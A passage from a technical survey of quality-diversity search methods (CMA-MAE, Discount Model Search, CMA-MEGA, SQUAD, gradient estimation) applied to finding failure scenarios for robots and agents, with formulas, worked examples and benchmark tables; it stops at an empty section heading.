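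A real crash objective is constant only in parts of the search, so the choice of t₀ matters. With t₀ = 0, a harmless scenario scores 0, fails to beat the threshold and is not added to the archive, so an emitter surrounded by harmless scenarios gets almost no guidance. Setting t₀ to −1 would let harmless scenarios into the archive, but it would also spread the search through harmless regions. In a new cell, a crash would offer an improvement of 2 and a harmless scenario would offer 1. After 69 crashes in a cell, another crash there would offer slightly less than 1, and the search would start to rank harmless scenarios in new cells higher.

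For objectives that vary, Fontaine and Nikolaidis offer a conjecture instead of a theorem. The search first climbs towards a peak, as CMA-ES would. The thresholds around the peak then rise until neighbouring cells all offer about the same improvement, and density descent pushes the search outwards from this plateau. They assume that the best scenarios for all cells form one connected region in the parameter space. As with the line operator, this assumption may not hold when failures have several unrelated causes. The search would then probably depend more on restarts to move between groups of failures.

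### Benchmark results

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared the algorithms on the linear-projection benchmark and the planar arm, with 100 parameters and a grid of 100 × 100 cells. In the plateau version of the benchmark, the objective is constant over the permitted range. Each run used 5.4 million evaluations, and the figures are averages over 20 runs with α = 0.01 and t₀ = 0. None of these tasks involves testing an agent.

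| Coverage | Sphere | Rastrigin | Plateau | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.8% | 47.9% | 47.1% | 74.1% |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 60.4% | 56.5% | 52.2% | 75.6% |
| CMA-ME | 42.8% | 53.1% | 34.5% | 75.9% |
| CMA-MAE | 83.3% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 79.2% |

The differences on the arm are small because most of the grid is easy to fill and the arm can reach only about 80.2% of the cells. On the sphere, CMA-MAE also has the highest QD-score per cell, at 64.9, compared with 49.1 for the line operator and 36.5 for CMA-ME. Its lead comes entirely from coverage. Its average elite scores 78, compared with 85 for CMA-ME, because the additional cells lie far from the peak and have lower best values.

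The CMA-ME results in the table are weaker than those of the version first published, because Fontaine and Nikolaidis left out its original restart and selection rules to isolate the effect of the ranking. With those rules restored, CMA-ME covered 55.1% of the sphere grid and 51.1% of the plateau grid, more than plain MAP-Elites on both. CMA-MAE still covered 28 percentage points more of each grid than CMA-ME, so the thresholds clearly help, but by less than the table suggests.

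### Choosing the learning rate and the grid

CMA-MAE does not need a precise value of α. On the sphere, coverage was 79.4% with α = 0.001, 83.3% with 0.01 and 76.2% with 0.1. It fell to 6.1% with α = 0 and 43.5% with α = 1. The plateau shows the same pattern, except that coverage was highest with α = 0.1, at 83.2%.

The starting threshold has little effect as long as it lies below the scores the search is likely to find. Raising it from 0 to 40 lowered coverage on the sphere from 83.5% to 80.1%, and raising it to 80 lowered it to 43.9%. A cell stays empty if its best possible score is below the starting threshold. A tester searching for failures could set a high starting threshold to ignore conditions in which the agent does reasonably well, but the archive would then no longer show where the agent is safe.

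The right α depends on the number of cells. On a finer grid, each cell receives fewer candidates, so each candidate has to move the threshold further. If N candidates with the same objective value C spread evenly over M cells, the average threshold is

C − (C − t₀)(1 − α)^(N/M).

Setting this equal for two grids gives the conversion formula

α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ,

where r is the number of cells in the second grid divided by the number in the first. For example, an α of 0.01 on a 100 × 100 grid corresponds to 0.039 on a 200 × 200 grid and 0.22 on a 500 × 500 grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested 25 grid sizes with this formula, and the QD-score of CMA-MAE hardly changed.

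The other algorithms were much more sensitive to grid resolution. CMA-ME got worse on coarser grids, while MAP-Elites got worse on finer ones, where it has more elites to choose parents from. CMA-ME therefore beat MAP-Elites on a 500 × 500 grid but lost on a 100 × 100 one, so a comparison on a single grid is weak evidence of which is better. The missing rules also contributed to CMA-ME's loss on the coarse grid, which may help explain why it was well ahead in the experiments of Fontaine and colleagues.

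CMA-MAE's performance collapsed on grids coarser than 200 × 200 when Fontaine and Nikolaidis increased the linear-projection benchmark to 1,000 parameters. Random changes to so many parameters move the measures so little that a whole batch can land in one cell, and the thresholds don't show which direction leads out of it. On a 300 × 300 grid, CMA-MAE covered 32.3% of the sphere benchmark, compared with 23.1% for the line operator and 3.4% for CMA-ME.

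The conversion formula does not account for the simulation budget, which is a problem for slow simulators. The main benchmark runs produced an average of 540 candidates per cell, enough to close more than 99% of the gap between t₀ and a constant objective. The joystick search tested 10,000 scenarios on 2,500 cells, or four per cell. With α = 0.01, four visits close only 4% of the gap, so the search might run most of its simulations around the single worst failure. Raising the thresholds as far as in the benchmark would take an α of about 0.74. Nobody seems to have tested this adjustment, but the arithmetic suggests that a small budget needs a much larger α than the benchmark default.

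### Two searches for robot failures

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses CMA-MAE to look for failures in robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The objective is the estimated failure rate in an environment, and the measures describe how the policy represents that environment internally. All acceptance thresholds start at 0, so under the standard acceptance rule, an environment can enter the archive only if at least one failure was observed in it. Estimated failure rates often tie, since ten rollouts can give only 11 different values, and density descent is useful for choosing among tied environments.

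*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search for terrains difficult for Cassie, a two-legged robot. In each iteration, ten emitters propose 20 terrains each, and the simulator runs each terrain 20 times, for a total of 4,000 rollouts. One iteration takes about 30 seconds on graphics processors. At that rate, the 10,000 iterations of the benchmark experiments would take about three and a half days and 40 million rollouts. One finding was that the controller steers the robot to one side on narrow platforms.

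When outcomes vary, a lucky or unlucky run moves a threshold only by the fraction α, which limits how far it can misdirect the search. A single run can still distort the separate record of best scenarios, so the terrain search penalizes terrains whose results vary a lot between runs. The terrains it found were much more consistent than those found without the penalty.

### Cheaper covariance matrices

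As with CMA-ES, CMA-MAE's memory use and computing time per candidate grow with the square of the number of parameters. Each emitter needs its own full covariance matrix, which for 20,000 parameters has 400 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes in double precision. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) replaces the full matrix with substitutes that need less memory and computing time, and leaves the threshold rule unchanged.

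- The diagonal version, sep-CMA-MAE, stores one number per parameter. It learns how widely to vary each parameter but cannot learn that two parameters should change together.
- The limited-memory version, LM-MA-MAE, stores a small number k of direction vectors, here 40. It can represent some combined changes, and its cost grows with kn.
- OpenAI-MAE uses the same fixed spread in every direction and adapts only the mean.

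They compared the versions over 2 million evaluations on a single processor core.

| Version | Sphere, 100 parameters: coverage | Sphere, 1,000 parameters: minutes | Arm, 1,000 joints: coverage | Arm, 1,000 joints: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 64% | 195.6 | 76% | 193.4 |
| Limited-memory | 65% | 13.4 | 77% | 13.3 |
| Diagonal | 66% | 3.9 | 76% | 4.2 |
| Fixed spread | 1% | 2.7 | 72% | 3.2 |

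Tjanaka and colleagues expected the full matrix to produce the best archives, but the diagonal version did just as well in about a fiftieth of the time. All the versions with an adaptive spread filled only about 3% of the cells on the sphere with 1,000 parameters, so using a matrix that takes less computation does not stop batches from landing in one cell.

The time saved matters less when simulation is slow. With 1,000 parameters, the full matrix took about 6 milliseconds per evaluation, negligible next to a rollout of several seconds. A tester with a few dozen scenario parameters has little reason to give up the full matrix. The faster versions become necessary when there are thousands of parameters, as in the neural network controllers for walking robots that Tjanaka and colleagues trained next. These had about 19,000 to 21,000 parameters, and the aim was to find many good ways of walking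 rather than failures.

On the four-legged Ant robot, the diagonal version reached a QD-score of 730,000, compared with 444,000 for MAP-Elites. Its score fell to 387,000 with α = 1, which removes the gradual thresholds. On the Half-Cheetah robot, α = 1 did as well as α = 0.001, so the benefit depends on the task. The search simulated each controller only once. Afterwards, Tjanaka and colleagues ran every stored controller ten more times and rebuilt the archive from the averages. A tester could check an archive of failures in the same way with modest extra computation.

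The diagonal version does not succeed on every large problem. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested it in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) on a task that arranges coloured circles to resemble a target image. The diagonal version covered 0.46% of the cells, compared with 5.8% for CMA-MAEGA, a variant of CMA-MAE that uses exact gradients. Part of this gap comes from the extra information in the gradients, so the gap does not show that a full matrix would have helped.

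### Replacing the thresholds with a learned model

A table of thresholds also works poorly with many measures, because the cells become too large. With ten measures, 10,000 cells amount to only 2.5 intervals per measure. Scenarios in the same cell share a threshold, so if their objective values are also equal, CMA-MAE cannot favor the one closer to unexplored territory. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this on the sphere benchmark with ten measures in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*. CMA-MAE proposed 540 candidates per iteration, but late in the run they landed in only about 30 cells.

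One remedy is to measure density without cells. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, proposed Density Descent Search, which stores a sample of the measures found so far and estimates the density at a point y as

D(y) = 1/(Nh) Σ K(‖y − yᵢ‖/h).

Here y₁, …, y_N are the stored measures, K is a smooth function that gives more weight to nearby points, and the bandwidth h sets how far each point's influence extends. CMA-ES then moves towards low density. Because the estimate changes smoothly, it can distinguish two candidates that would share a cell. But the method doesn't use the objective, so in a failure search it would not favour crashes over harmless scenarios.

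Discount Model Search (DMS) trains a neural network that takes a scenario's measures and returns a smooth estimate of the threshold, called a discount. DMS then combines this estimate with the objective.

1. Initialise. Train the network to return t₀ at the centres of a random selection of cells.
2. Propose and rank. Let the emitters propose candidates, simulate them, and rank them by their objective value minus the network's threshold.
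3. Store. Keep the best scenario for each cell in an ordinary archive.
4. Set targets. If a candidate beats its threshold t, its new target is (1 − α)t + αf, as in CMA-MAE. Otherwise the target is t.
5. Add empty points. Pick some unoccupied cells and give their centres a target of t₀.
6. Retrain the network on all these targets and return to step 2.

For example, two crashes with f = 1 might fall into the same cell, and the network might return thresholds of 0.62 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Their improvements are then 0.38 and 0.42, so the search moves towards the second. Without the empty points, training on explored regions can raise the network's output elsewhere, making unexplored regions look already exhausted. Performance dropped when Tjanaka and colleagues removed the empty points, and as few as ten per iteration were enough to restore it.

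They tested DMS on nine benchmarks with 100 parameters each. The table gives average coverage over 20 runs for seven of them.

| Benchmark | DMS | CMA-MAE | Density Descent Search | MAP-Elites with line operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 2 measures | 95.9% | 81.0% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Sphere, 10 measures | 89.2% | 7.0% | 60.1% | 29.2% |
| Sphere, 20 measures | 96.0% | 9.1% | 84.3% | 65.9% |
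| Sphere, 50 measures | 87.0% | 24.2% | 74.3% | 55.8% |
| Constant objective, 2 measures | 79.0% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 45.1% |
| Constant objective, 10 measures | 79.8% | 15.6% | 60.1% | 7.6% |
| Arm, 2 measures | 80.2% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 75.6% |

CMA-MAE does worse than the line operator on the sphere with ten or more measures, while DMS stays above 85%. When the objective is constant, DMS fills more cells than Density Descent Search, which surprised the researchers because Density Descent Search looks only for diversity. With two measures, DMS beats CMA-MAE by 15 points on the sphere and 22 with a constant objective, so it may be worth considering even for an ordinary two-dimensional archive.

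Because the network can take many inputs, users can define the variety they want with a set of example images instead of a few hand-picked numbers. Each image becomes the centre of a cell. In one test, the search arranged triangles to resemble 1,000 pictures of clothing, with all 784 pixels as measures. DMS filled 72.3% of the cells and CMA-MAE filled 63.9%. On pictures of handwritten digits, both filled more than 99%, and their QD-scores did not differ significantly. Tjanaka and colleagues suspect that small errors in the network's thresholds make the ranking less accurate when a task requires precise optimisation. This could be a disadvantage when searching for the exact point at which an agent fails.

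Training the network takes time. A run on the two-measure sphere took 398 seconds with DMS and 121 with CMA-MAE. In a task that generates photographs of faces, the runs took 4,740 and 4,690 seconds, a much smaller relative difference, because evaluation took up most of the time. The overhead would also be relatively small with a slow simulator. DMS still has to simulate every candidate, because its network predicts thresholds and not the outcome of a scenario. The experiments mostly used small networks, and none of them searched for an agent's failures.

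## Using exact gradients of the objective and the measures

CMA-ME and CMA-MAE use only the objective and measure values of each scenario, so they need many evaluations to find which changes help. Some simulators can also return gradients, which describe how each of these values would respond to a small change in each scenario parameter. Differentiable quality diversity (DQD) is the special case of the quality-diversity problem in which gradients of the objective and all the measures are available. Fontaine and Nikolaidis defined it in 2021 and proposed two algorithms for it, OMG-MEGA and CMA-MEGA. Researchers have tested these algorithms and their successors mainly on mathematical benchmarks and image generators, and none of the experiments below tests an agent.

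### Turning gradients into a step

The gradient ∇f has one entry per scenario parameter and points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Each measure mⱼ has its own gradient, ∇mⱼ. A search has to change the measures to reach new cells and raise the objective to find worse failures, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis combine both aims in a weighted sum:

g(θ) = c₀ f(θ) + Σ cⱼ mⱼ(θ).

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. One step uphill on g is therefore

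θ′ = θ + c₀ ∇f(θ) + Σ cⱼ ∇mⱼ(θ).

The coefficient c₀ sets how far the step goes towards a higher objective. Each cⱼ sets how far it goes towards a higher value of measure j, or a lower value if cⱼ is negative.

With two measures, the search has to choose only three coefficients, however many parameters a scenario has. CMA-ES learns a covariance matrix for 1,000 parameters mostly from the last 4 million or so evaluations. For three coefficients, the same estimate gives 36 evaluations, which is a single batch in these experiments. However, all the steps from a given scenario lie in the three-dimensional space that the gradients span, so the search cannot try any other direction until it moves to a new scenario.

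Suppose a cooking scenario has two parameters, the stove's distance and the user's attention, and currently stands at θ = (0.50, 0.60). The measures are the user's apparent rationality, m₁, and the distance between pot and stove, m₂. Suppose also that the simulator returns these gradients:

- ∇f = (0.6, −0.8), so the task gets harder with a farther stove and a less attentive user.
- ∇m₁ = (0, 1), so the user appears more rational when more attentive.
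- ∇m₂ = (1, 0), so the second measure rises with the stove's distance.

With the coefficients (0.10, 0.05, −0.20), the step is

0.10 (0.6, −0.8) + 0.05 (0, 1) − 0.20 (1, 0) = (−0.14, −0.03),

and the new scenario is (0.36, 0.57). The stove moves closer because the largest coefficient is the negative one for distance. The task also becomes slightly easier, even though c₀ is positive, because the change in distance outweighs the push towards a higher objective. The scenario may still be worth keeping if nothing else occupies its cell.

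### OMG-MEGA: random coefficients

OMG-MEGA (Objective and Measure Gradient MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence) replaces the Gaussian noise in MAP-Elites with this step. An arborescence is a branching tree in graph theory, and the name refers to how the search branches out along the measures. The algorithm picks a random elite, computes its gradients and draws the coefficients from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. It uses the absolute value of c₀, so the objective's gradient always pushes towards higher objective values.

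Before taking the step, OMG-MEGA scales every gradient to the same length. On the planar arm, the objective's gradient had a length of about 0.01 and the measures' gradients about 100, so without scaling, equal coefficients would give the objective about a ten-thousandth of each measure's influence. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a version without scaling and tuned its step size separately. Coverage fell from 92.1% to 67.3% on the sphere, from 77.0% to 26.0% on the Rastrigin function and from 44.1% to 7.0% on the arm.

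### CMA-MEGA: learning the coefficients

CMA-MEGA (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence) uses CMA-ES to learn which coefficients improve the archive. It keeps one current scenario θ and a Gaussian distribution over the coefficients, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

1. Differentiate. Evaluate θ, offer it to the archive, compute the gradients and scale them to the same length.
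2. Branch. Draw λ sets of coefficients and add the resulting steps to θ, which gives λ candidates.
3. Evaluate. Run each candidate without computing its gradients, offer it to the archive and record its improvement Δ.
4. Rank. Sort the candidates by improvement, as in CMA-ME.
5. Move. Add to θ a weighted average of the best-ranked steps, multiplied by a learning rate η.
6. Adapt. Update μ and Σ with the usual CMA-ES rules.
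7. Restart. If the archive has not changed, move θ to a random elite and reset the coefficient distribution to a mean of zero and its initial spread. Return to step 1.

In the kitchen example, suppose the candidate with coefficients (0.10, 0.05, −0.20) fills an empty cell. A second candidate, with coefficients (0.20, −0.10, 0.10), gives the step (0.22, −0.26) and improves an occupied cell, so it ranks second. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and η = 1, θ moves by about (−0.02, −0.11), to (0.48, 0.49). Averaging the coefficients with the same weights gives about (0.13, 0, −0.10), and CMA-ES shifts its mean towards this average. The next batch will therefore tend to raise the objective and bring the stove closer.

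CMA-MEGA does not take the absolute value of c₀, so it can learn to lower the objective when that helps fill the archive. In a failure search, it could then pass through scenarios that the agent handles well to reach a different kind of failure.

### Results with 1,000 parameters

Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran each algorithm for 10,000 iterations with batches of 36, on a grid of 100 × 100 cells. They also tested a version of MAP-Elites that combines the line operator with gradient steps on the objective alone. The table shows average coverage over 20 runs.

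| Method | Sphere | Rastrigin | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ME | 1.2% | 1.8% | 57.0% |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 14.3% | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Line operator and objective gradient | 17.4% | 8.9% | 60.3% |
| OMG-MEGA | 92.1% | 77.0% | 44.1% |
| CMA-MEGA | 100% | 100% | 74.2% |

On the sphere and Rastrigin benchmarks, the gradients of the measures account for almost all of the difference in performance. A step along a measure's gradient changes all of that measure's parameters at once, which makes these benchmarks unusually favourable to gradients. OMG-MEGA misses some cells because its steps do not shrink near the edge of the measure space and often overshoot. On the arm benchmark, OMG-MEGA reaches the edges but leaves many gaps in between, and even the method that uses only the objective's gradient does better.

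The budget of 10,000 iterations does not limit the number of gradients per iteration. CMA-MEGA computes gradients for one scenario per iteration, so with one objective and two measures it computes 30,000 gradients, alongside about 370,000 evaluations. OMG-MEGA computes them for every scenario it samples, or about 1.08 million gradients. In a neural network, a gradient usually takes more computation than an evaluation because it requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass.

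This omission does not explain CMA-MEGA's lead. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also ran the gradient-free methods for 100 times as many iterations, or 36 million evaluations. The line operator then covered 41.3% of the sphere grid and 62.7% of the arm grid, still well below CMA-MEGA. CMA-MEGA's shorter run would use as much computation as these longer runs only if each gradient took as much computation as about 1,200 evaluations.

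### CMA-MAEGA: adding gradual thresholds

CMA-MEGA uses the same ranking rule as CMA-ME, so it also tends to leave good regions early. Fontaine and Nikolaidis introduced CMA-MAEGA alongside CMA-MAE in 2023. It replaces the ranking rule with CMA-MAE's gradually rising acceptance thresholds but keeps CMA-MEGA's gradient steps and its way of learning coefficients.

The standard benchmarks barely distinguish CMA-MEGA from CMA-MAEGA. With 100 parameters, both covered 100% of the cells on the sphere, Rastrigin and plateau versions of the linear-projection benchmark. CMA-ME covered only 34.5% on the plateau version. Where the objective is flat, its gradient is zero, but the gradients of the measures still point toward new cells. On the arm benchmark, CMA-MAEGA covered 79.4% and CMA-MEGA 75.3%, out of a possible 80.2%. Fontaine and Nikolaidis conclude that the field needs harder differentiable problems.

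### Mixed results on generated faces

A harder problem is searching for photographs of faces. StyleGAN is a neural network that turns a latent vector, here 512 numbers, into an image of a face. CLIP, another network, scores how well an image matches a text. In the first test, the objective was the match with "Elon Musk with short hair", and the measures were the matches with two texts about red hair and blue eyes. Since both networks are differentiable, the search can compute how each latent number affects all three scores.

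Fontaine and Nikolaidis repeated the test with two other celebrities and different measures. They later used one of these versions to test CMA-MAE and CMA-MAEGA. The table shows coverage of a 200 × 200 grid, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Elon Musk | Beyoncé | Jennifer Lopez |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 25.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| CMA-ME | 26.2% | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| CMA-MEGA | 8.6% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
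| CMA-MEGA with Adam | 30.7% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| CMA-MAE | not run | 25.1% | not run |
| CMA-MAEGA with Adam | not run | 23.8% | not run |

Plain CMA-MEGA does far worse than the gradient-free methods. It improves greatly when Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, moves the current scenario in step 5, but it then leads the best gradient-free method in the 2021 tests by only 1.5 to 5 percentage points. On the Beyoncé task, CMA-MAE narrowly beats both gradient-based algorithms without computing gradients. OMG-MEGA is missing from the table because its gradients would have required too much computation.

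Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute these results to the ill-conditioned latent space of StyleGAN. A function is ill-conditioned if it changes sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, as height does in a long, narrow valley. An ordinary gradient then points mostly across the valley instead of along it. CMA-MAE can learn the valley's direction, because its covariance matrix describes all 512 latent numbers. The matrix in CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA describes only the three coefficients, so it cannot correct the gradients themselves. Adam can partly correct for differences in scale between individual parameters.

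Gradients helped more on StyleGAN2, a later generator with a better-conditioned latent space. Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched its 9,216-dimensional latent space for pictures of Tom Cruise at different ages and with different hair lengths. They also penalised latent vectors far from typical ones, because distant vectors can produce unrealistic images. CMA-MAEGA covered 18.6% of the cells and CMA-MEGA 14.9%, compared with 8.8% for the line operator. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left out CMA-ME and CMA-MAE because a full covariance matrix would have needed about 85 million entries, so this experiment alone does not show how much of the improvement over the line operator comes from gradients.

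### Soft Quality-Diversity: spreading scenarios without a grid

CMA-MAEGA uses gradients to propose scenarios but still relies on a grid to judge them. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of measures, and the grid's boundaries have no useful gradient. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replace the grid with a smooth score for a whole set of scenarios. Each scenario is like a lamp in the measure space, with a brightness equal to its objective value. The brightness at a point s comes from whichever scenario shines most strongly there:

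v(s) = maxᵢ f(θᵢ) exp(−‖s − m(θᵢ)‖² / 2w²),

where w sets how far the light reaches. A crash with f = 1 contributes 1 at its own measures, 0.61 at a distance of w and 0.14 at a distance of 2w. The Soft QD Score is the total brightness over the measure space. As w shrinks towards zero, the score, after rescaling, approaches the ordinary QD-score on a grid fine enough to give each scenario its own cell.

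The total brightness is hard to compute directly because the areas that the lamps light up overlap. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis add up the contributions of the individual scenarios, subtract an upper estimate of the overlap between each pair and ignore overlaps among three or more. The result is a lower bound on the score. Without a constant factor, it is

Σ f(θᵢ) − Σ √(f(θᵢ) f(θⱼ)) exp(−‖m(θᵢ) − m(θⱼ)‖² / γ²),

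where the second sum runs over all pairs and γ² = 8w². For two crashes with f = 1 and γ = 1, the expression equals 1 if their measures are identical, so the second crash adds nothing. It rises to 1.63 when they are a distance of 1 apart and to 1.98 at a distance of 2. Scenarios with low objective values repel each other only weakly, so they mostly improve first and spread out later. A larger γ gives more variety at the expense of the objective.

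Their algorithm, SQUAD (Soft QD Using Approximated Diversity), starts with a random set of scenarios and uses Adam to increase this expression. To save time, it computes the repulsion only between close neighbours, usually the nearest 16. Removing the repulsion reduced the QD-score on the image-composition task with coloured circles from about 5,070 to 90. SQUAD also stretches bounded measures onto an unlimited scale, and removing this step reduced the QD-score on the same task by about 40%.

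SQUAD does best with many measures. On the Rastrigin benchmark with 1,024 parameters, CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA were slightly ahead with four measures, but SQUAD had the highest average with 16. Its lead over CMA-MAEGA in QD-score was not statistically significant, mainly because CMA-MAEGA's results varied widely between runs. On the image-composition task, which has five measures, SQUAD's average objective was 83.4, compared with 74.8 for CMA-MAEGA, while coverage was about the same.

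### Treating every target behaviour as an objective

Lin and colleagues also do without a grid, but they pull scenarios towards targets instead of pushing them apart. They scatter a large number of target points, for example 10,000, over the measure space. Each target s defines its own objective,

f(θ) exp(−‖s − m(θ)‖² / γ²),

which is high if a scenario has a high f and measures close to s. This turns quality diversity into multi-objective optimisation, the search for good compromises between competing goals. No single scenario can do well on all the targets, so the algorithm looks for a much smaller set in which every target has at least one good scenario.

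Lin and colleagues try two ways of scoring a set. One takes the best scenario for each target and adds up the results, and the other concentrates on the target that the set serves worst. Both work poorly in their basic form, because taking a maximum or minimum leaves most scenarios without a useful gradient. The worst-target version covered just 0.1% of the cells on the image-composition task. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the maximum of a list of values aᵢ with the smooth approximation

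μ log Σ exp(aᵢ/μ),

where μ is now a smoothing parameter. If two scenarios score 0.9 and 0.8 on a target and μ = 0.1, the result is 0.93. The gradient gives the better scenario 73% of the weight and the other 27%, so both can improve. With smoothing, the worst-target version covered 6.3% of the cells, compared with 5.8% for CMA-MAEGA and 5.7% for SQUAD.

The next table compares the methods on StyleGAN2. The two-measure task is the search for Tom Cruise, and the seven-measure task is to find varied photographs of a film-noir detective. The percentages are of 512 cells, so they are not comparable with those from the 200 × 200 grid. Lin and colleagues took the results for SQUAD and the older methods from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis.

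| Method | Coverage, 2 measures | QD-score, 2 measures | Coverage, 7 measures | QD-score, 7 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | 32.4% | 13,410 | 6.0% | 2,550 |
| Smooth sum over targets | 12.5% | 6,260 | 3.7% | 3,080 |
| Smooth worst target | 11.5% | 7,380 | 3.6% | 2,950 |
| CMA-MEGA | 19.7% | 8,700 | 0.6% | 270 |
| CMA-MAEGA | 15.9% | 6,820 | 0.9% | 390 |
| Diagonal CMA-MAE, no gradients | 0.4% | −590 | 0.2% | 20 |

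The last row suggests that gradients matter on StyleGAN2, since diagonal CMA-MAE can handle 9,216 parameters and still finds almost nothing. With two measures, SQUAD has about twice the coverage and QD-score of CMA-MAEGA, and the multi-objective methods roughly match CMA-MAEGA. With seven measures, the multi-objective methods have the highest QD-scores. However, when the average objective is multiplied by the effective number of distinct images, CMA-MAEGA scores 99 on the seven-measure task and the smooth sum scores 19. The smooth sum's set contains some good images in many different cells, but its average image is poor.

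The comparison also favours SQUAD somewhat, because Hedayatian and Nikolaidis matched the number of evaluations but not gradients. SQUAD updated 256 latent vectors 175 times, which requires about 44,800 backward passes. CMA-MAEGA computes three gradients per batch of 16, so it would need about 7,900 backward passes for the same number of evaluations. A fairer test would match computing time.

In the later runs, CMA-MEGA beat CMA-MAEGA on the two-measure task, the reverse of the 2023 result. These runs were about an eighth as long as those in 2023, with roughly one evaluation per archive cell, so CMA-MAEGA's thresholds may have had too little time to rise. CMA-MAEGA may therefore not be the better choice for a tester with a small evaluation budget.

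### Where scenario searches have exact gradients

The most natural use for these methods is testing perception on images. A generator could turn a latent vector into a street scene, which a pedestrian detector would then process. The objective would be the detector's error, and the measures could be the image's brightness and another network's estimate of the fog. The setup is the same as in the search for faces, with the detector in place of CLIP. The tester needs access to the detector's weights, because its outputs alone do not provide gradients.

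Differentiable simulators extend exact gradients to moving systems. They let software compute how each quantity in the simulation depends on earlier ones, back to the scenario parameters. The agent must be differentiable too, because its actions affect later states.

Most closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions change what it observes next, do not meet these conditions. Many simulators provide no derivatives, and planning software often chooses between discrete options, such as overtaking or waiting. A tiny change in a parameter can decide whether two objects collide. Gradients can also become useless over a long run. A small disturbance that grows by 5% at each step is about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps.

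Binary failure scores, such as crash or no crash, have zero gradient almost everywhere, even in a differentiable simulator. So do measures that count events, such as the number of collisions. Instead of a binary score, a tester can sometimes use a smoother objective, such as the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle.

In the kitchen test, only the distance between pot and stove has an exact gradient. To use gradients of the completion time or the user's apparent rationality, a search usually has to estimate them from additional rollouts.

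## Estimating gradients when the simulator gives none

A tester whose simulator returns no gradients can estimate them by averaging the effects of random perturbations, by training a network that predicts future reward, or by differentiating a learned model of the simulator. Most experiments with these methods trained walking robots by searching for policy weights, whereas a failure search keeps the agent fixed and varies the scenario.

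### Averaging random perturbations

An evolution strategy tries many small random changes and averages them, giving each one a weight that depends on its score. Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

∇f(θ) ≈ 1/(Nσ) Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

where ε₁, …, ε_N are random vectors from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the perturbations. They draw the vectors in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, which makes the estimate more accurate.

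Suppose the cooking scenario again has a stove distance of 0.50 and a user attention of 0.60. With σ = 0.1 and two mirrored pairs, the simulator might return these scores:

| ε | Scenario | f |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 0.70) | 0.48 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.52 |
| (1, −1) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.64 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.40, 0.70) | 0.36 |

The weighted sum of the four vectors is (0.24, −0.32). Dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives (0.6, −0.8), the same gradient as in the earlier kitchen example. Replacing f with a measure gives that measure's gradient from the same four scenarios, so additional measures require no extra rollouts.

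The example recovers the gradient exactly only because the objective is linear and the two pairs are at right angles. Estimates from random directions get less accurate as the number of parameters grows. On a smooth objective without noise, 50 mirrored pairs give an estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.91 for 9 parameters, 0.58 for 100, 0.22 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 20,000. A similarity of 1 means the estimate points the same way as the true gradient, and 0 means it is at right angles to it.

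### The price of one step

A gradient estimate from N perturbed scenarios, each run R times, takes N·R rollouts before the search tries any new scenario. Tjanaka and colleagues used N = 100 and R = 1, then ran 100 ordinary evaluations, so each iteration took 200 rollouts. At these settings, the joystick search's budget of 10,000 rollouts would allow 50 iterations, or five if each scenario needed ten rollouts.

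The number of rollouts needed also rises with the number of emitters. The search for difficult terrains ran ten emitters and used 4,000 rollouts per iteration. Estimating a gradient for each emitter from 100 perturbed terrains would add 20,000 rollouts to each iteration, making the total six times as large.

Tjanaka and colleagues do not add the perturbed solutions to the archive. A tester could add them without running more simulations, since each is a complete scenario whose objective and measures are already known. This would get some further use from the simulations run to estimate gradients, although most of these scenarios would be close to one another.

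### Learning a critic

A critic is a neural network Q(s, a) that predicts the total reward an agent will collect after taking action a in state s. It learns from recorded rollouts. For a policy π with weights θ, the gradient of the total reward is approximately the average over recorded states of

∇θ π(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a), with a = π(s).

The second factor gives the change in the action that would raise the predicted reward fastest, and the first factor converts that change into a change in the weights. A trained critic can supply gradients for any number of policies without new rollouts.

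This works because the objective is a sum of rewards, one for each time step. Many measures do not have this form. For example, walking experiments usually measure the share of time each foot touches the ground, which depends on the whole run. Tjanaka and colleagues therefore did not train critics for their measures.

Nilsson and Cully's PGA-MAP-Elites (Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites), from 2021, adds a critic to the MAP-Elites loop. It creates half of each batch with the line operator. For the other half, it picks random elites and uses the critic to improve each one with several gradient steps before simulating it. These steps raise the objective, but most of the variety has to come from the line operator.

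### CMA-MEGA with estimated gradients

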